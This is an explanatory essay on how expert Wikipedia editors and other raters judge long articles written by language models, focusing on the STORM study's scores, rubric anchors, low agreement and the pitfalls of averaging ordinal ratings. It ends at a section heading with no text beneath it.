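# How expert editors rate long articles written by language models, and how to read their disagreement

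## What does it mean to have expert editors rate a generated article?

In expert-editor rating, researchers measure how well a language model writes by asking expert editors to judge articles it has produced. An expert editor is someone with substantial experience editing that kind of text, which for encyclopedia articles usually means a long-standing Wikipedia volunteer. Expert-editor rating is a form of human evaluation, which Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, define as the use of human annotators to examine and assess a model's output. An annotator, or rater, is anyone who judges an article in a study.

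The articles run from about a thousand words to several thousand, with headings and citations. A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training, so the systems that produce these articles add a search step. They find documents on the web or in a library of papers, draft an outline, write each section using those documents, and cite sources for their sentences. OpenAI, Perplexity and Elicit offer products of this general kind.

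Research on long generated text has grown quickly, and human evaluation has not kept pace. Mei and colleagues used language models to sort papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics meetings. They counted 289 papers on long-form generation in 2023, 192 of which used human raters. For 2025 they counted 806, of which 351 used human raters, so the share fell from two thirds to 44%. Their category is broad, including summaries and chatbot dialogue, but the direction is clear enough.

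### Counting shared words

Raters cost money, and researchers have long wanted a formula to replace them. The usual formulas count the words that a generated text shares with a reference text, typically one written by a person on the same subject. ROUGE, which dates from 2004, is a common choice for summaries. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, is the number of reference words that appear in the generated text divided by the total number of words in the reference.

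Suppose the reference contains the sentence "The lighthouse opened in 1871 after two wrecks". The false generated sentence "The lighthouse closed in 1871 after two wrecks" matches seven of the reference's eight words and scores 0.88. The true sentence "Mariners first saw its lamp in 1871, following a pair of shipwrecks" matches only "in" and "1871" and scores 0.25.

In *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) trace much of the trouble with word-overlap scores to datasets that supply only one reference text, so a correct answer in different words gets a low score. They add that counting overlaps is a poor way to measure how one sentence relates to the next. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that these scores have matched human judgement only weakly since they were introduced, and that they work less well on complex text with varied vocabulary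 and syntax.

Much of that evidence comes from short texts. Whole articles add another difficulty because, as *GEIS* (2026) points out, an article may be valid under several outlines. A history of a lighthouse can go by date, or it can cover the building, the keepers and the wrecks in turn, and a good article of one kind may share little with a good article of the other. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared its system, STORM, with a simpler rival. STORM scored 45.8 on ROUGE-1 and the rival 44.3, yet Wikipedia editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 judgements. ROUGE does detect large differences, since a model that wrote with no sources scored 25.6 in the same test, but it is not much help in comparing two competent systems.

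### Scores, comments and preferences

Suppose two systems, A and B, each write an article about the lighthouse at Marram Point, a made-up place. Each article has about 2,500 words and about thirty citations. Researchers remove the system names and give both articles to two Wikipedia editors, Ruth and Daniel.

The researchers can ask for scores. Each editor then rates each article on several criteria, or named qualities such as coverage, using a scale of, say, 1 to 7. Many scales include a written description, called an anchor, for some or all of the points. The anchor for a 3 in organisation might be "sections overlap and the order is hard to follow". Ruth gives A's article 5 for organisation, and Daniel gives it 3.

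They can also ask for free-form comments. Daniel writes that A's article tells the story of the 1903 storm twice. Ruth writes that the footnote for a keeper's drowning leads to a page of tide tables. Comments like these show where a fault is, while Becker and colleagues note that scale ratings often come with no explanation and no pointer to the passage at issue. But comments can't be averaged, and because Ruth doesn't mention the storm, we can't tell whether she missed the repetition or didn't mind it.

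Researchers can instead ask the editors which of two articles is better. Editors can give this pairwise preference without agreeing on what a 5 means. Ruth and Daniel both pick A, even though they disagree about its organisation. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) explain in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that a comparison captures relative but not absolute quality, so both articles might still be bad.

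A study can use all three at once, as Shao and colleagues did. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand, 26% used yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% Likert scales (ordered points, for instance from "very poor" to "very good") and 21% other numeric scales. Some papers used more than one of these. The count has no separate category for free comments.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

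Ruth's and Daniel's ratings of one article's organisation differ by two points. Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different raters' judgements of the same items match. Researchers report it as a plain percentage or as a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches expected by chance.

Researchers report agreement because they care about reliability, which is how far a measurement would come out the same with other raters or on another occasion. Agreement is the usual evidence of reliability, but it is incomplete. Ruth might give the same article a 4 next month, and a study that collects her rating only once would miss the change. A low agreement figure is hard to interpret by itself because, as Mei and colleagues warn, it can reflect both real subjectivity in the task and design faults such as unclear instructions. Only 46% of papers in the hand-coded sample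 reported an agreement figure, the median panel had three raters, and no paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Validity is separate from agreement. It is how well a measurement captures the quality that the researchers want to measure. If Ruth and Daniel both give A's article 7 for verifiability because it has thirty footnotes, and neither opens one, they agree perfectly but have measured the number of footnotes instead of verifiability.

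The main argument for recruiting experienced editors is that readers who have never worked under Wikipedia's rules may see nothing wrong with a fluent article that breaks them. The editors who took part in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) judged model-written text against the site's content policies, above all neutral point of view, verifiability and the ban on original research, which rules out conclusions that no published source has drawn. Their expertise doesn't guarantee that they agree with one another more than other readers do.

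An item-level judgement concerns one article, such as A's article on Marram Point, while a system-level judgement concerns the average over everything system A wrote. Averages are steadier than single scores. Suppose an editor's score for one article is typically 1.5 points from the mean score of a very large panel. If researchers average 40 such scores for one system, and the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 1.5 divided by the square root of 40, or about 0.24 points. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If Ruth marks everything low, her errors all point the same way, and collecting more scores from her will not remove them.

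*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares experts' rankings of research reports from six systems with the scores of an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score texts in place of a person. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 at the system level and 0.25 at the item level. A method that is adequate for ordering systems can be a poor guide to any single report. The system-level figure is fragile, though, because there were only six systems, and leaving out one of them raised it to 0.70.

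### The labour of judging a long article

The experts in that study took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which comes to at least 300 hours of work, or over $9,000 at the average wage of $31 an hour. When the experts also judged relevance, coverage and citations separately, three reports took 90 minutes.

Even then, they picked five to eight central claims in each report and checked the evidence only for those. The shortcut is understandable, because if opening a source and finding the relevant passage takes four minutes, checking all thirty footnotes in the Marram Point article would take two hours.

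A rater who doesn't open the cited sources can only guess at an article's verifiability, because the worst errors do not show on the page. Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, uses a detector to flag participants' text that a chatbot may have written. Its January 2026 post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, reports that more than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-sounding source that did not contain the information. Much of the participants' work was presumably pasted from ordinary chatbots, so the rate is unlikely to be the same for a system that writes from retrieved documents.

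Raters also have many things to judge. Becker and colleagues sort text quality into four groups. Intrinsic quality covers accuracy, freedom from bias and the standing of the sources. Contextual quality covers completeness and relevance. Representational quality covers clear, consistent and concise expression. The last group covers whatever the particular task requires, such as creativity in dialogue. A rater judges all four in one reading, and an article can easily do well on one and badly on another. The account of the 1903 storm, for example, may be lively and well placed but inaccurate. Celikyilmaz and colleagues observe that, outside machine translation, many text-generation tasks have no established set of criteria.

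Finally, there is no answer key for an article. Ruth may expect an article on a lighthouse to focus on the keepers and their families, while Daniel wants the optics and the fog signal. An article of 2,500 words cannot cover both fully, and neither editor is mistaken. Hwang and colleagues cite the lack of a single correct answer as a reason that absolute scores are hard to assign to long reports and that many researchers use comparisons instead.

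### How rarely researchers have asked editors

Given the cost, it is no great surprise that few studies have gone to experienced editors. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed work, published from 2014 on, that built and tested an automatic method of producing Wikipedia content. From 4,909 records, more than half of them duplicates, they kept 51 papers. Forty-four of these used computed metrics, mostly of similarity to some existing text. Ten had people without Wikipedia experience, or people whose experience played no part in their selection, review the output; these were typically crowdworkers and students. Seven put generated text on Wikipedia and watched what became of it. Only four had experienced or active Wikipedia editors evaluate the text. (The counts overlap, since some papers used several methods.)

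None of the four closely resembles the Marram Point case. Piccardi and colleagues asked editors about suggested sections for articles, and three papers by Kaffee and colleagues dealt with short summaries. The four don't include the STORM study, which did show full articles to Wikipedia editors. Reeves and Simperl acknowledge that their search terms may have missed relevant papers and that they read only work in English, so "four" is better read as "very few" than as an exact count.

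Piccardi and colleagues used both editors and crowdworkers, and the two groups differed significantly because the editors weighed their own views of what a suitable section would be as well as the wording. This is some evidence that editors notice things other readers miss, but it also means that their ratings partly reflect personal opinion. Reeves and Simperl think editor evaluation is more likely than other human evaluation to show whether a text could survive on Wikipedia, but they stress that the groups in these studies were small and that the editors judged individually. They argue that a few favourable ratings do not guarantee that a text is suitable for a site where no editor's opinion counts for more than another's. This is a fair objection to treating two editors' scores as the community's verdict. It matters less when the aim is only to learn which of two systems writes better,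 because the editors then need to be typical but not authoritative.

Panels can be larger when the text is short. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) describes a pilot in which 375 editors saw machine-written descriptions for 3,968 articles within a month and a half. The more experienced editors were better at choosing which ones to use. A short description is about a line long, so an editor can judge it almost at a glance.

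Reeves and Simperl thought the most informative alternative was to publish generated text on Wikipedia and follow the edits. But editors may delete the text or never touch it, and the studies that tried this had no formal framework for assessing the edits. The method became harder to use in March 2026, when, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the English Wikipedia community banned the addition of text from AI chatbots, with allowances for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. A researcher who wants experienced Wikipedians' opinion of a generated English article now more or less has to ask them for it away from the live site.

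## How did Wikipedia editors rate the articles written by STORM?

Shao and colleagues asked ten editors to judge STORM's articles on a separate website rather than on the live Wikipedia. The study is small, but they collected scores, comments and preferences on the same articles. They also reported how much the editors agreed, which fewer than half of papers on long generated text do, by Mei and colleagues' count.

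### Two systems and twenty subjects

STORM and oRAG (outline-driven retrieval-augmented generation), the system it was compared with, both search the web, draft an outline and write the article section by section, with GPT-4 doing the final writing. They differ in how much research they do first. oRAG searches for the subject, prompts a model to outline an article from the results, then searches again with the section titles. Shao and colleagues chose it because it had the best automatic scores of the three simpler systems they tried.

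STORM first prompts a model to list related subjects and collects the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these, the model proposes five points of view, and STORM adds a sixth for basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one point of view might be that of an event planner, who would want to know about transport and budgets. For each point of view, the model writes a question, turns it into web searches, answers it from the results, and then writes another question based on the answer. It does this for up to five rounds per point of view, or up to thirty questions in total, and finds about 100 different sources per article on average. The model also drafts an outline from its own knowledge and revises it using these questions and answers.

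Language models train on Wikipedia, so a model may partly recite an article it has already seen. Shao and colleagues therefore started from the 100 most-edited pages of each month from February 2022 to September 2023. They kept the pages that an automatic tool graded B-class or better, a standard that only about 3% of Wikipedia's pages meet, and drew 20 subjects at random for the editors. The generated articles could run to roughly 3,000 words.

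They also removed the subject's own Wikipedia page from the search results, which was a wise precaution. In the tests in *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), newer research agents were told not to use the target Wikipedia page, but 34% of the statements from Perplexity's agent still cited it directly.

Going by the editors' comments, the subjects included Typhoon Hinnamnor, the 2022 Australian Football League final, a re-recorded Taylor Swift album and LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor. All of these had plenty of recent coverage online, and a subject documented mainly in a local archive would be a harder test. In *STORM*, a 2024 review for the Signpost, the Wikipedia editors' own newspaper, Bayer describes trying the system on the German Press Council, which has few good sources in English. The reference list was solid apart from pages on Luxembourg's press council, the German Ethics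 Council, and Germany and the UN Security Council.

### The editors and their task

Shao and colleagues recruited editors through a page on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers from Wikipedia and its sister projects coordinate, and by writing to active editors who had recently approved articles. Ten editors took part, each with at least 500 edits. Three had one to five years of experience, four had six to ten, and three had more than fifteen. Lam and Jiang (2025), two of the researchers, give the number of editors as 20 in their course slides, *Knowledge Curation*, but the paper has ten throughout.

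The 500-edit minimum is low, since a person could reach it by correcting spelling. People who approve articles are better suited to rating them, because they already decide whether other people's drafts are ready for readers. Shao and colleagues do not report how many of the ten editors they found each way.

Two editors judged each of the 20 pairs of articles. If the work was spread evenly, each of the ten editors read four pairs, or eight articles, for $50. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed about half an hour per report when they judged several qualities separately. At that speed, eight articles would take four hours, and the editors would earn about $12.50 an hour. They may have read faster, and some presumably took part out of interest. One of the researchers told Bayer that STORM cost about 84 cents per article with GPT-4, so its twenty articles cost less than $17 to write, compared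 with $500 to judge.

The editors used a web application that displayed each article beside snippets from the sources it cited, so they could check a sentence against its evidence without opening each source. But a snippet may not show the context of a passage or the reputation of the site it came from.

An editor scored each article from 1 to 7 for interest, organisation, relevance, coverage and verifiability, using a written description of each point on the scale, and added comments. The study used Wikipedia's standard for verifiability, which also rules out original research. In a separate online questionnaire, the editors chose the better article of each pair. Afterwards they compared a STORM article they had just reviewed with the human-written Wikipedia article on the same subject, and rated how useful they thought STORM would be.

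Shao and colleagues do not report whether the editors knew which system had produced each article, or in what order they read the two. The editors did know that the articles were machine-written. One praised what "the AI" had done, and another complained that "they still have not fixed" the problem with neutrality. The second editor's opinion of earlier articles seems to have carried over to this one.

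### The scores

STORM had the higher mean on four of the five criteria, and the two systems were nearly equal on verifiability. Each mean below averages 40 scores, from two editors on each of 20 articles. The p-value, from a paired t-test, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if editors on average rated the two systems equally. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

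| Criterion | Mean, oRAG | Mean, STORM | Scores of 4 or more, oRAG | Scores of 4 or more, STORM | p-value | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 0.077 | 0.349 |
| Organisation | 3.25 | 4.00 | 45.0% | 70.0% | 0.005 | 0.221 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 0.347 | 0.256 |
| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 57.5% | 67.5% | 0.084 | 0.346 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.843 | 0.388 |

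In the overall choice, editors preferred STORM's article 26 times and oRAG's 14 times.

The ten mean ratings are all 4.15 or lower on a seven-point scale, and Shao and colleagues count 4 as the lowest good score. On average, the editors found both systems' articles passable, and they mostly preferred STORM's.

The clearest difference between the systems is in organisation, where the gap is three quarters of a point and the p-value is the only one under 0.05. The editors agreed least about organisation and most about verifiability, where the systems hardly differed. Editors can agree least where the systems differ most clearly because alpha depends on how closely two editors' ratings of the same article match, while the p-value concerns the average gap between systems. For example, if Ruth gives STORM's article a 3 and oRAG's a 2, while Daniel gives them 5 and 4, they disagree by two points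 about each article, but both rate STORM's one point higher.

All five alphas are low by the usual rules of thumb. Shao and colleagues report them in a footnote but don't specify which form of the coefficient they used or whether each value covers both systems' articles together.

### Ratings and articles

The percentages in the table make sense only as shares of the 40 ratings, although Shao and colleagues describe them as shares of articles. For example, 57.5% of 40 ratings is 23, but 57.5% of 20 articles would be 11.5. In the abstract, they write that more of STORM's articles are organised "by a 25% absolute increase", and they repeat this claim about articles in the results section.

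Read that way, the gain in organisation is 28 good ratings against 18, and the gain in coverage is 27 against 23. For relevance the difference is a single rating. The ten extra good ratings for organisation could come from five subjects on which both editors rated only STORM's article as good, or from ten on which one editor did. The published figures are not detailed enough to tell which. The phrase "25% more articles" suggests that each article either was or was not organised, but agreement was so low that the two editors probably disagreed about whether a fair number of the articles were organised.

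The preference count, 26 for STORM and 14 for oRAG, has the same ambiguity. At one extreme, the two editors could have always agreed, both choosing STORM for 13 subjects and oRAG for seven. At the other, both could have chosen STORM for six subjects and split on the remaining 14. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the two editors made the same choice, which would have been useful to know and easy to count.

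### What the editors complained about

Shao and colleagues also sorted the comments on STORM's articles by the fault they mentioned:

| Fault | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Emotional or non-neutral wording | 12 |
| Joining of unrelated facts or sources | 11 |
| Missing important information | 6 |
| Wording that will date | 5 |
| Poor division into sections | 5 |

The most frequent complaint, raised by seven of the ten editors, was that the articles were not neutral in tone. Neutral point of view is one of Wikipedia's core content policies, but it was not among the five scoring criteria. An editor who disliked an article's tone could say so in a comment or lower a score meant for something else. One editor counted 17 uses of "significant" in the article on Lahaina, Hawaii. Another objected to a sentence that credited a film festival with highlighting "the power of stories". The editor conceded that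 the claim was in the source, but thought it sounded like promotion in an encyclopedia.

Shao and colleagues attribute the tone to the web pages that STORM retrieves, many of which are promotional. According to Bayer, STORM's published code filters out only sources that Wikipedians have listed as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Most publicity material isn't on those lists.

The second complaint is that the articles include facts that only the model has connected with the subject. Ordinary fact-checking would miss this, because each fact may be true and have a real source, but Wikipedia's rules count making such a connection as original research. The article on Typhoon Hinnamnor included American opinion polls, as well as links to climate change that the editor wanted removed unless a source had made the connection. The one on the Australian football final digressed at length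 about the band KISS. On their project page, Shao and colleagues call such material "red herrings" and consider it a bigger problem than invented facts.

A separate check points the same way. Shao and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to test whether the cited passages supported each sentence, and it accepted about 85% of sentences. One of the researchers then reviewed the rejected sentences in ten articles. Of these, 47% had no citation and 27% had been wrongly rejected. The next most common problem, at 14%, was an inference that the sources did not justify. For example, the Lahaina article cites a page on Hawaiian religion for the claim that religion has always been paramount in the town, but the page does not mention Lahaina. Ten articles and one checker are limited evidence, but the check did not depend on the editors' opinions.

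These stray connections seem to be one reason that editors sometimes preferred oRAG's article to STORM's. Of the 14 choices in favour of oRAG, Shao and colleagues set aside three that contradicted the editor's own scores. In more than half of the rest, the editor had given STORM's article the lower score for verifiability. Shao and colleagues suggest that STORM makes these errors because it gathers more material, which gives the model more opportunities to connect facts wrongly. If so, the nearly equal mean scores for verifiability are a little misleading, because the extra research produced a kind of error that some editors minded a great deal.

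The smaller categories mostly concern craft. One editor objected to "now" in the article on Cyclone Batsirai because the word goes out of date, and another objected to "as of December 13" because it had no year. The article on LK-99 mentioned a simulation study but gave too little detail about its analysis. Two complaints, perhaps from the same editor, were about too many headings. A reader can fix most of these faults in a few minutes, but not a false connection hidden in a plausible paragraph.

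The counts are numbers of mentions, so one editor who strongly dislikes digressions could account for several. More importantly, Shao and colleagues published no such table for oRAG. It also writes from web search results, and editors may have found its articles just as promotional.

### Comparison with human articles, and the usefulness survey

Editors compared the generated articles with the human-written ones only in comments. One editor credited a STORM article with "a bit more background information" than Wikipedia's, and another found the machine-written articles deeper. However, Shao and colleagues report that editors found the generated articles less informative than the Wikipedia pages, and conclude that they trail well-revised human work. That is probably right, but they report no 1-to-7 scores for the human articles, so the size of the gap is unknown. Scoring a human article blind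 alongside the other two would have measured the gap and given the scale a reference point. If the Wikipedia page had averaged 4.5 for organisation, STORM's 4.00 would look much better than it does against the maximum of 7.

In a survey, ten editors rated three statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. All ten agreed that STORM could help in their own pre-writing stage, which includes collecting sources, outlining and drafting. Lam and Jiang's slides show that seven agreed somewhat and three strongly. Eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new subject. Seven thought it potentially useful to the Wikipedia community, two were neutral and one disagreed. The Decoder's *Stanford AI experiment "STORM" generates Wikipedia-style articles* reported that about 30% of the editors thought STORM might not be useful to the community, but that figure includes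 the two who were neutral.

Unanimous agreement among the ten editors is weaker support than it sounds, because the statements claimed only that STORM "can be" helpful or is "potentially useful". The editors answered after reading finished articles, and did not prepare an article with STORM and compare the result with their usual way of working. They had also volunteered for a study of machine-written articles, so strong opponents of such text may have stayed away.

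An editor can approve of a research aid and still want its prose kept out of the encyclopedia. One reader of Bayer's review, the editor PAC2, objected that Wikipedians like doing research and writing, and that Wikipedia really needs a larger and more diverse community. The English Wikipedia's March 2026 ban on chatbot text had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The previous guideline covered only new articles generated from scratch.

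### The age of the articles

STORM used GPT-3.5 to generate its questions and GPT-4 to write its articles, and models have improved a great deal since. Lam and Jiang illustrate part of the change with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, on which the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 2.7 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 25.3. An exam does not measure how well a model arranges an article, but STORM's 4.00 for organisation is still not a reliable estimate of what editors would give a current system. In February 2026, *Wiki Live Challenge* still found a substantial gap when it compared newer agents, including ones that ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 recent Good Articles, a grade that Wikipedia editors award after a review. Newer versions of those agents have since been released.

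The study's design has remained useful longer than its scores. *DataSTORM* (2026) tested a system that writes news analysis from a database of armed conflicts, and compared it with OpenAI's deep research tool. As in the earlier study, two experienced people evaluated each of 20 subjects, but these were journalists, with an average of 13.3 years in the profession. They had a human expert's article on the same subject as a reference, whereas the Wikipedia editors turned to the human version only after they had finished scoring.

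In the published analysis of comments, the journalists praised DataSTORM for a clear and distinctive angle in 32.5% of comments, and in 25% they faulted the rival for lacking a human voice or not explaining why the events mattered. The expert's article presumably helped the journalists judge by a common standard. It may also have drawn their attention to the angle, since it was supplied to show how a human expert had framed the subject.

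## What do the points on the scale mean, and are the criteria separate?

The Wikipedia editors in the STORM study scored articles using only a rubric that describes every point on every scale, with no expert's article for comparison. How we interpret a mean of 4.00 for organisation therefore depends on the wording of those descriptions.

Shao and colleagues first worked with two experienced Wikipedia editors to write a five-point rubric for an LLM judge, covering interest, organisation, relevance and coverage. For the human editors, they expanded the scales to seven points and added one for verifiability. The old anchors for 1 to 5 became 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, with the same wording, and they wrote new anchors for 2 and 6.

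### Where "good" begins

Shao and colleagues treat any score of 4 or more as a sign of good quality in their results, but the anchors for 4 describe something more modest.

| Criterion | Anchor for 4 begins | Anchor for 5 begins |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | "Moderately engaging" | "Quite engaging" |
| Organisation | "Organized" | "Good organization" |
| Relevance | "Generally on topic" | "Mostly on topic and focused" |
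| Coverage | "Acceptable breadth" | "Good coverage" |
| Verifiability | "Generally verified" | "Well-supported" |

The claim that more of STORM's ratings were for "organized" articles is fair, since "organized" is the first word of the anchor for 4. The similar claim about "good coverage" is not fair, because a 4 allows for an article that overlooks some relevant points. An editor who thought an article's coverage was good should have given it a 5.

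Without a count of how often the editors chose each point, the published figures set only loose limits on how many scores were 5 or higher. STORM's 40 coverage scores average 4.00, so they total 160. Thirteen of them were 3 or lower and contributed at most 39 points, so the other 27 total at least 121. That is 13 more than if all 27 were 4s. Each score can add at most three of those extra points, so at least five scores, and possibly all 27, were 5 or higher. For oRAG, the same arithmetic allows anything from none to 23.

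*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) puts "Good" at a different point on its scale. Two raters scored machine-written continuations of encyclopedia and news passages on a five-point scale where 3, the middle point, means "Good", 2 means "Fair" and 1 means "Very Poor". A middle score is therefore stronger praise in that study than in STORM's, so comparing means across studies without reading the anchors is risky.

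### Faults that count twice

The anchors for the five criteria overlap, so the criteria are not fully separate. To earn a 5 for interest, an article needs "a well-structured narrative", which is also a matter of organisation. A 3 for interest describes an article "lacking depth", which sounds like coverage. The top anchor for relevance requires every detail to contribute to "a comprehensive understanding of the topic", and the top anchor for coverage rules out irrelevant information. An editor who follows the rubric closely may therefore have to mark down the article on the Australian football final under both relevance and coverage for its digression about KISS.

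The overlap between relevance and coverage probably comes from Wikipedia's Good Article criteria, on which Shao and colleagues based their own. Wikipedia puts breadth (addressing the main aspects of the topic) and focus (avoiding unnecessary detail) under one heading. Shao and colleagues gave focus its own scale, relevance, but also left it in the coverage scale.

Another problem with the coverage anchor for 4 is that it fits both an article that strays into minor details and one that leaves out relevant points. Suppose Ruth gives the Marram Point article a 4 because it lists every keeper's pets, and Daniel gives it a 4 because it never mentions the fog signal. Their scores agree, but Ruth would ask the writer to cut material and Daniel would ask the writer to add some.

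Overlap between the criteria matters most when a reader adds up the evidence. STORM had the higher mean for interest, organisation, relevance and coverage, but these may not be four separate advantages, since the editors may have found its articles more interesting largely because they were better organised. Correlations between each editor's scores on the different criteria would help to show whether this happened, but Shao and colleagues do not report them. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) consider it unrealistic to treat such criteria as independent, since one quality may depend on another. They recommend that raters also state an overall preference, as the editors who rated STORM did.

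### The missing scale for neutrality

Under Wikipedia's good article criteria, an article should be well written, verifiable, broad in coverage, neutral, stable and, if possible, illustrated. The STORM evaluation has no scales for the last three. Leaving out stability and illustration made sense, because stability concerns disputes between editors on the live site and STORM produces only text. Leaving out neutrality is harder to justify, and tone turned out to be the editors' most common complaint. The evaluation does have a scale for interest, which is not one of the six criteria.

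Wikipedia does want its articles to be interesting. Its featured article criteria, which apply to the site's best work, call for prose that is "engaging and of a professional standard". But the top anchor for interest describes "a compelling narrative that consistently stimulates interest", and the top anchor for organisation includes "a clear argument". A magazine editor would want both. An encyclopedia article should describe other people's arguments without making its own, and a writer seeking a compelling narrative will easily slip into promotion.

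STORM's article on Taylor Hawkins, the Foo Fighters drummer who died in 2022, for example, calls him an "unforgettable icon" and says his death "sent shockwaves through the music world". The section about his death is headed "Tragic Passing". One editor might give this a high score for interest because the story is vivid, while another might give it a low score because the tone is wrong for an encyclopedia and no other scale covers tone. The mean score for interest could combine both reactions to the same sentences.

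### What counts as verifiable

For verifiability, the editors' standard included Wikipedia's no original research policy, under which an article may not combine statements from two sources to imply a conclusion that neither contains. The policy's example is a sentence that sets the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace beside the 160 wars since its creation. Both halves may have reliable sources, but together they imply that the UN has failed, and that conclusion needs a source too.

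The same policy allows some statements to appear without a citation. For example, an editor can write that Paris is the capital of France, because sources plainly exist and nobody is likely to object.

The STORM rubric matches this policy only loosely. Its anchors for 1 to 6 describe how many claims have evidence and how good that evidence is, and only the anchor for 7 mentions original research. Suppose every sentence of an article has a sound citation, but two paragraphs connect facts in a way that no source does. An editor who scores by the proportion of supported claims could give it a 6 ("almost every claim is substantiated"), while one who thinks a breach of a core policy spoils the article could give it a 3. Both scores would be reasonable. This ambiguity matters because Shao and colleagues blamed false connections between facts for many of STORM's low verifiability scores.

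### What an average assumes

Scores from 1 to 7 are ordinal: they put articles in order without showing how far apart they are. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that researchers could relabel a five-point scale A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, and lose no information. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts. When we average a 3 and a 5 to get 4, we treat the scores as interval and assume that 5 is as far above 4 as 3 is below it.

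STORM made its seven-point scale by adding anchors at 2 and 6 to a five-point scale, which split the old scale's first and last steps. If the original five points were evenly spaced, the seven cannot be, because the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 would be about twice as wide as the others.

Researchers rarely discuss the assumption that the points on a scale are evenly spaced. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from specialist conferences. Of the 85 that used rating or Likert scales, 68 treated the scores as interval data, and only three of those justified it. Amidei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual statistical tests are fairly robust with ordinal data, but also examples in which such tests missed real differences or found false ones.

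A study can check whether its findings depend on equal steps between the points. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of machine-written peer-review feedback, reports medians, the share of ratings at 4 or more, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and concludes that its main findings do not. The medians and shares support this, but Syiem and Velloso would object to the test because it subtracts one score from another before ranking the differences. They recommend ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between points from the data instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. For STORM, the share of organisation ratings at 4 or more rose from 45% to 70%. That share depends only on the order of the points, so uneven steps are unlikely to explain the improvement.

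Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averages can mislead even when a rater perceives equal steps, because raters must round their opinions to whole numbers. In their model, raters round up. Suppose Ruth privately values both of A's articles at 2.9, and B's at 2.1 and 3.1. She gives A two 3s, and B a 3 and a 4. B now has the higher average, 3.5 against 3.0, although Ruth privately values A's articles more on average, at 2.9 against 2.6. Rounding can reverse the order only if the private averages are less than a point apart. All five gaps in the STORM study are smaller than a point, but with 40 scores per system, rounding would have to consistently raise one system's scores more than the other's, so I don't expect it to explain much.

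Differences between raters are a bigger worry. A constant difference in harshness cancels out when both editors score both articles, but a difference in how widely they spread their scores does not. Suppose Daniel thinks that no machine-written article deserves less than 3 or more than 5, while Ruth uses the whole scale:

| Editor | A's article | B's article |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who uses 1 to 7 | 3 | 6 |
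| Daniel, who uses 3 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.5 |

B wins by half a point. But Daniel prefers A by his full range of scores, while Ruth prefers B by only half of hers. If we convert each score to a position within the editor's own range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, A averages 0.67 and B 0.42, so A wins.

The conversion isn't obviously right either, because it assumes that Daniel's 5 and Ruth's 7 stand for equally good articles. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging across raters is sound only if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same scores. In translation, researchers can come close to this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect version. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that open-ended writing can be excellent in too many different ways for this to work. An encyclopedia article can be excellent in fewer ways than a short story,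 but Ruth's and Daniel's tastes in lighthouse articles suggest that there are still many.

A shared example can still help raters. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021), crowdworkers rating stories failed to distinguish model-written text from human-written references, while English teachers succeeded. The crowdworkers' judgements improved when they saw the two kinds of text together.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested their argument. They asked 90 crowdworkers to judge stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, and listed five results they expected, such as a preference for each model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched two of the five. When the crowdworkers instead estimated the probability that one system was a better writer than another, the results matched all five. The difference between the methods is smaller than these counts imply,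 because two of the three misses were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. In the third, crowdworkers rated the largest model above the human writers, and the main reason to call this a mistake is that people in an earlier study could not tell the two apart.

An average can hide a disagreement. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) gives the example of a four-point scale on which one judge picks 2, "disagree", and another picks 4, "strongly agree". The mean is 3, "agree", which neither judge chose. The paper still recommends looking at both the averages and the separate scores, which seems sensible.

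### Asking what an editor would do with the article

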